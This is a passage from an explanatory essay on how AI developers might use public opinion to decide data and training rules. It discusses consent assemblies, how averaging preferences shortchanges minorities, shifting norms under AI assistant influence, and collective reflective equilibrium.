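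Researchers could also measure how strongly people feel. Baum accepts that this can break a cycle, but it requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings, and some people hold values that they won't trade for anything. One person may believe that nobody should ever use her writing without permission, and another that nobody should ever hold up medical research. An accurate measure would treat both views as infinitely strong, and they conflict. Capping their strength would misrepresent both people. Asking how much each would pay avoids infinite answers but gives richer people more influence.

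### A majority can't give someone else's permission

No voting rule can turn a majority's willingness into consent from people who refuse. If 80 of 100 patients agree to share their scans and 20 refuse, a developer has permission to use only the 80 patients' scans. Gabriel describes rights as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that resist being added up across people. By the same reasoning, if 80 patients refused, the other 20 could still donate their scans.

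A developer therefore has to ask the people concerned whether it may use their data, rather than infer permission from survey percentages.

The main reply is that data often isn't one person's to give or withhold. A family's group chat contains everyone's messages, and a genetic test reveals something about the patient's siblings. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues argue in *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) that asking each individual is sometimes impossible, as with cameras in public places, and that the harm from data collection often falls on whole communities. One person's refusal also achieves little, since the developer can train the model on other people's data and then use it on the person who refused. Defaults are collective too, because they apply to people who haven't chosen anything.

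This shows that some rules have to be collective, but a collective rule doesn't mean that each person has consented. A parliament can tax people who voted against the tax, as long as it can justify the tax on grounds other than their consent. Similarly, a law might let a cancer registry keep the records of patients who object, if gaps would make the registry useless and the risk to each patient was small. That argument is much harder to make for a chatbot, because its developer can easily do without any one user's chats.

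### Consent assemblies

Kyi and colleagues propose making collective decisions about data through "consent assemblies", modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland and France have used for questions such as abortion and climate policy. A regulator or company would submit a written request describing what it wants to do with the data, why, and what the effects might be. An independent body, perhaps the national data protection authority, would then choose members of the public at random.

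Organisers of existing assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and select 30 to 200 members from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, gender and other traits. Kyi and colleagues suggest also balancing attitudes to privacy, because people who volunteer to discuss it may care unusually strongly about it. Members would hear from companies, regulators, lawyers and campaigners, negotiate conditions, and agree to the request or refuse it. The power to refuse would give them much more influence than participants had in the developers' exercises described earlier.

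Each assembly would consider one purpose, such as advertising, and set separate terms for different kinds of organisation and data. This fits the experiments on health records, in which a general yes or no hid large differences between uses. It would also avoid a new assembly for every company.

Kyi and colleagues recognise that an assembly could override people who have more to fear than the average member. They would let some groups, such as historically marginalised ones, make their own decisions, which would apply to everyone in the group. But a majority within the group could still override the rest. If 75% of an assembly of disabled people agreed to share medical records, the other 25% would not have consented.

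It would be more accurate to say that an assembly authorises a use of data. Individuals could keep the right to opt out of whatever it approves, at least where their data can be separated from other people's. The assembly would then mainly decide what happens to the data of people who say nothing. Somebody has to decide that, and a hundred briefed citizens have a better claim to than a company's product team. Nobody yet knows how well this would work, because Kyi and colleagues developed the idea as a design for a possible future and leave trials to later research.

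### Outvoted minorities

Following public opinion can leave minorities with less than proportional influence, even when developers average people's preferences instead of holding a vote. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed a proposal to turn each person's answers on the Moral Machine into a set of weights and program self-driving cars with the average.

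For example, the method could be applied to a model that recommends data projects by scoring them on public benefit and on respect for permission. If 70% of the public care only about benefit and 30% only about permission, the average weights are 0.7 and 0.3. On a graph with the two weights as axes, the two groups' weights point in directions 90 degrees apart, but the average points only 23 degrees away from the majority's, since arctan(0.3/0.7) ≈ 23°. If the possible choices are spread evenly in all directions, the minority gets its way in 23/90, or about 26%, of the disputes, which is less than its 30% share of the public. When the groups are 150 degrees apart, and so disagree about most things, the minority gets its way in only about one in eight disputes.

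Strategic answers make this worse. Suppose that the majority pretends to dislike permission and reports a weight of 0.90 for benefit and −0.43 for permission. The averages become:

Benefit: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63

Permission: 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0

The model now gives no weight to permission, and the minority can't improve its position by changing its answers. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever neither group can gain by answering differently. Respondents to an ordinary poll have little reason to answer strategically. They would have more reason if a developer promised to act on the results. The thousands of template responses to the UK's copyright consultation show that interested groups do organise.

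Feffer and colleagues also consider other methods. Taking the median of each weight gives individuals no reason to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following one person chosen at random also gives nobody a reason to lie, and a 30% minority would get its way 30% of the time on average. But few people would want one randomly chosen person to set the rules for everyone.

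Following the local majority in each region doesn't protect minorities either. *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that regional rules may lead to moral relativism, while rules based on what most people feel may systematically discriminate against vulnerable groups. Minorities are better protected when collective decisions are limited to questions that need a single rule. Many questions don't need one. For example, a chatbot can give blunt answers to one user and gentle answers to another, and a developer can leave out the data of people who refuse consent.

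### Preferences as the wrong target

Perhaps developers shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all, however fairly they count them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises this challenge in its title. Gabriel gives several reasons for it: people sometimes want things that harm them, out of addiction or ignorance, and they have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Full information wouldn't remove all these problems, because a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.

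Gabriel would instead look for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair. They may support the same rule for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. A novelist might want developers to disclose their training data so that she can claim payment, and a patient might want the same disclosure to protect his privacy. Broad agreement can also be an illusion, since people who endorse "fairness" may mean different things by it.

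This objection applies to some surveys more than others. Zou's experiment on chatbot subscriptions measured what people would buy for themselves, which is a preference in the ordinary sense. YouGov asked what AI developers should be allowed to do, so the answers are closer to the moral beliefs that Gabriel thinks AI should follow. Respondents may still have been thinking mainly of their own interests, and the published percentages can't show how many were.

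### Norms that change

Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, which may contain errors that later generations will find obvious. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study a related danger in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, using a mathematical model in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. At each step, the assistant's estimate of its user's values moves part of the way towards the user's current values. Meanwhile, the assistant's influence pulls the user towards the estimate.

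Suppose a user's view on data sharing shifts from 0 to 1 on some scale, and the assistant's estimate of that view closes 10% of the remaining gap at each step. If the user's view stays at 1, the estimate after five steps will be 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. Until the estimate catches up, the assistant will keep pulling the user back towards the old view. Tomašev and colleagues find that a strong, fixed pull can leave whole groups stuck with outdated values, and that an assistant whose pull adapts may reduce this risk. In their model, values are outdated when they no longer suit social conditions, so the results can't show that newer values are morally better.

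Repeating surveys and giving rules an expiry date would help, but models may also influence the opinions the next survey measures. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's views on policy shifted after they wrote with an opinionated model. A chatbot that always describes training as "learning" could gradually lead the public to approve of it.

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how someone could deliberately bias AI systems by manipulating the public values they follow. Some influence is good, such as a campaign that changes opinions by explaining how training works. Baum therefore thinks society needs ethical standards to tell good influence from bad, and institutions to enforce them.

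### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues propose a middle way between obeying polls and ignoring them. Their proposal builds on reflective equilibrium, a method associated with Rawls, in which a person adjusts their judgments about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. In the collective version, the public provides the judgments about cases.

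Under this method, policymakers first set aside answers that depend on wording or mood, or that come from an unrepresentative sample. Ethicists, other experts and members of the public then help them compare the remaining opinions with several established ethical theories. An opinion gains weight with each theory that supports it, and policymakers should reject any opinion that most reasonable theories oppose, however popular it is. In the Moral Machine data, for example, the preference for saving more lives fits two of the three main theories that Savulescu and colleagues consider, while the preference for saving women over men fits none of them.

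In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare the method with referendums. They criticise referendums for often producing coarse results that leave out the reasons behind people's preferences.

In the European experiment on sharing health data, respondents supported opt-in and opt-out almost equally, but were much less willing to share their data if they couldn't refuse.

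The finding mostly passes the screening because it held in every region the study covered, although the choices were hypothetical. Savulescu and colleagues would also give less weight to answers that clearly conflict with people's behaviour. That test could mislead here, because people may want the option to opt out even if few of them use it.

The next step is to ask what each theory implies. These are plausible readings, and other philosophers might apply the theories differently:

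| Theory | Tell people and let them refuse? | Opt-in or opt-out? |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian: respect each person's dignity and don't sacrifice anyone's rights for others' benefit | Yes | Probably opt-in |
| Utilitarian: produce the most well-being overall | Yes, unless refusals would ruin valuable research | Probably opt-out for useful research |
| Contractualist: follow the rules people would choose without knowing their own position | Yes | Depends on how sensitive the data is |

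The method therefore strongly supports a rule requiring developers to tell people and let them refuse, but it doesn't settle what the default should be. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready procedure for cases in which the theories conflict. They suggest giving more weight to the theories that best match public opinion, but that wouldn't help here because the public was evenly split, so a parliament or a consent assembly would have to choose the default.

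The experts would also have a good deal of power, since they would decide which theories to use and how to apply them. Savulescu and colleagues themselves warn that relying on philosophers' intuitions could replace the tyranny of the majority with the "tyranny of the unusual few". The three theories in the table all come from Western philosophy. Gabriel mentions Ubuntu, a tradition from sub-Saharan Africa in which people are persons through their relationships with others. Reasoning from it might give a family more say over a relative's records than any of the three theories would.

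Research on the approach is now under way outside the West. According to a job notice posted by Bauer (2026), Savulescu helps lead a national programme in Singapore named after collective reflective equilibrium, whose subjects include AI.
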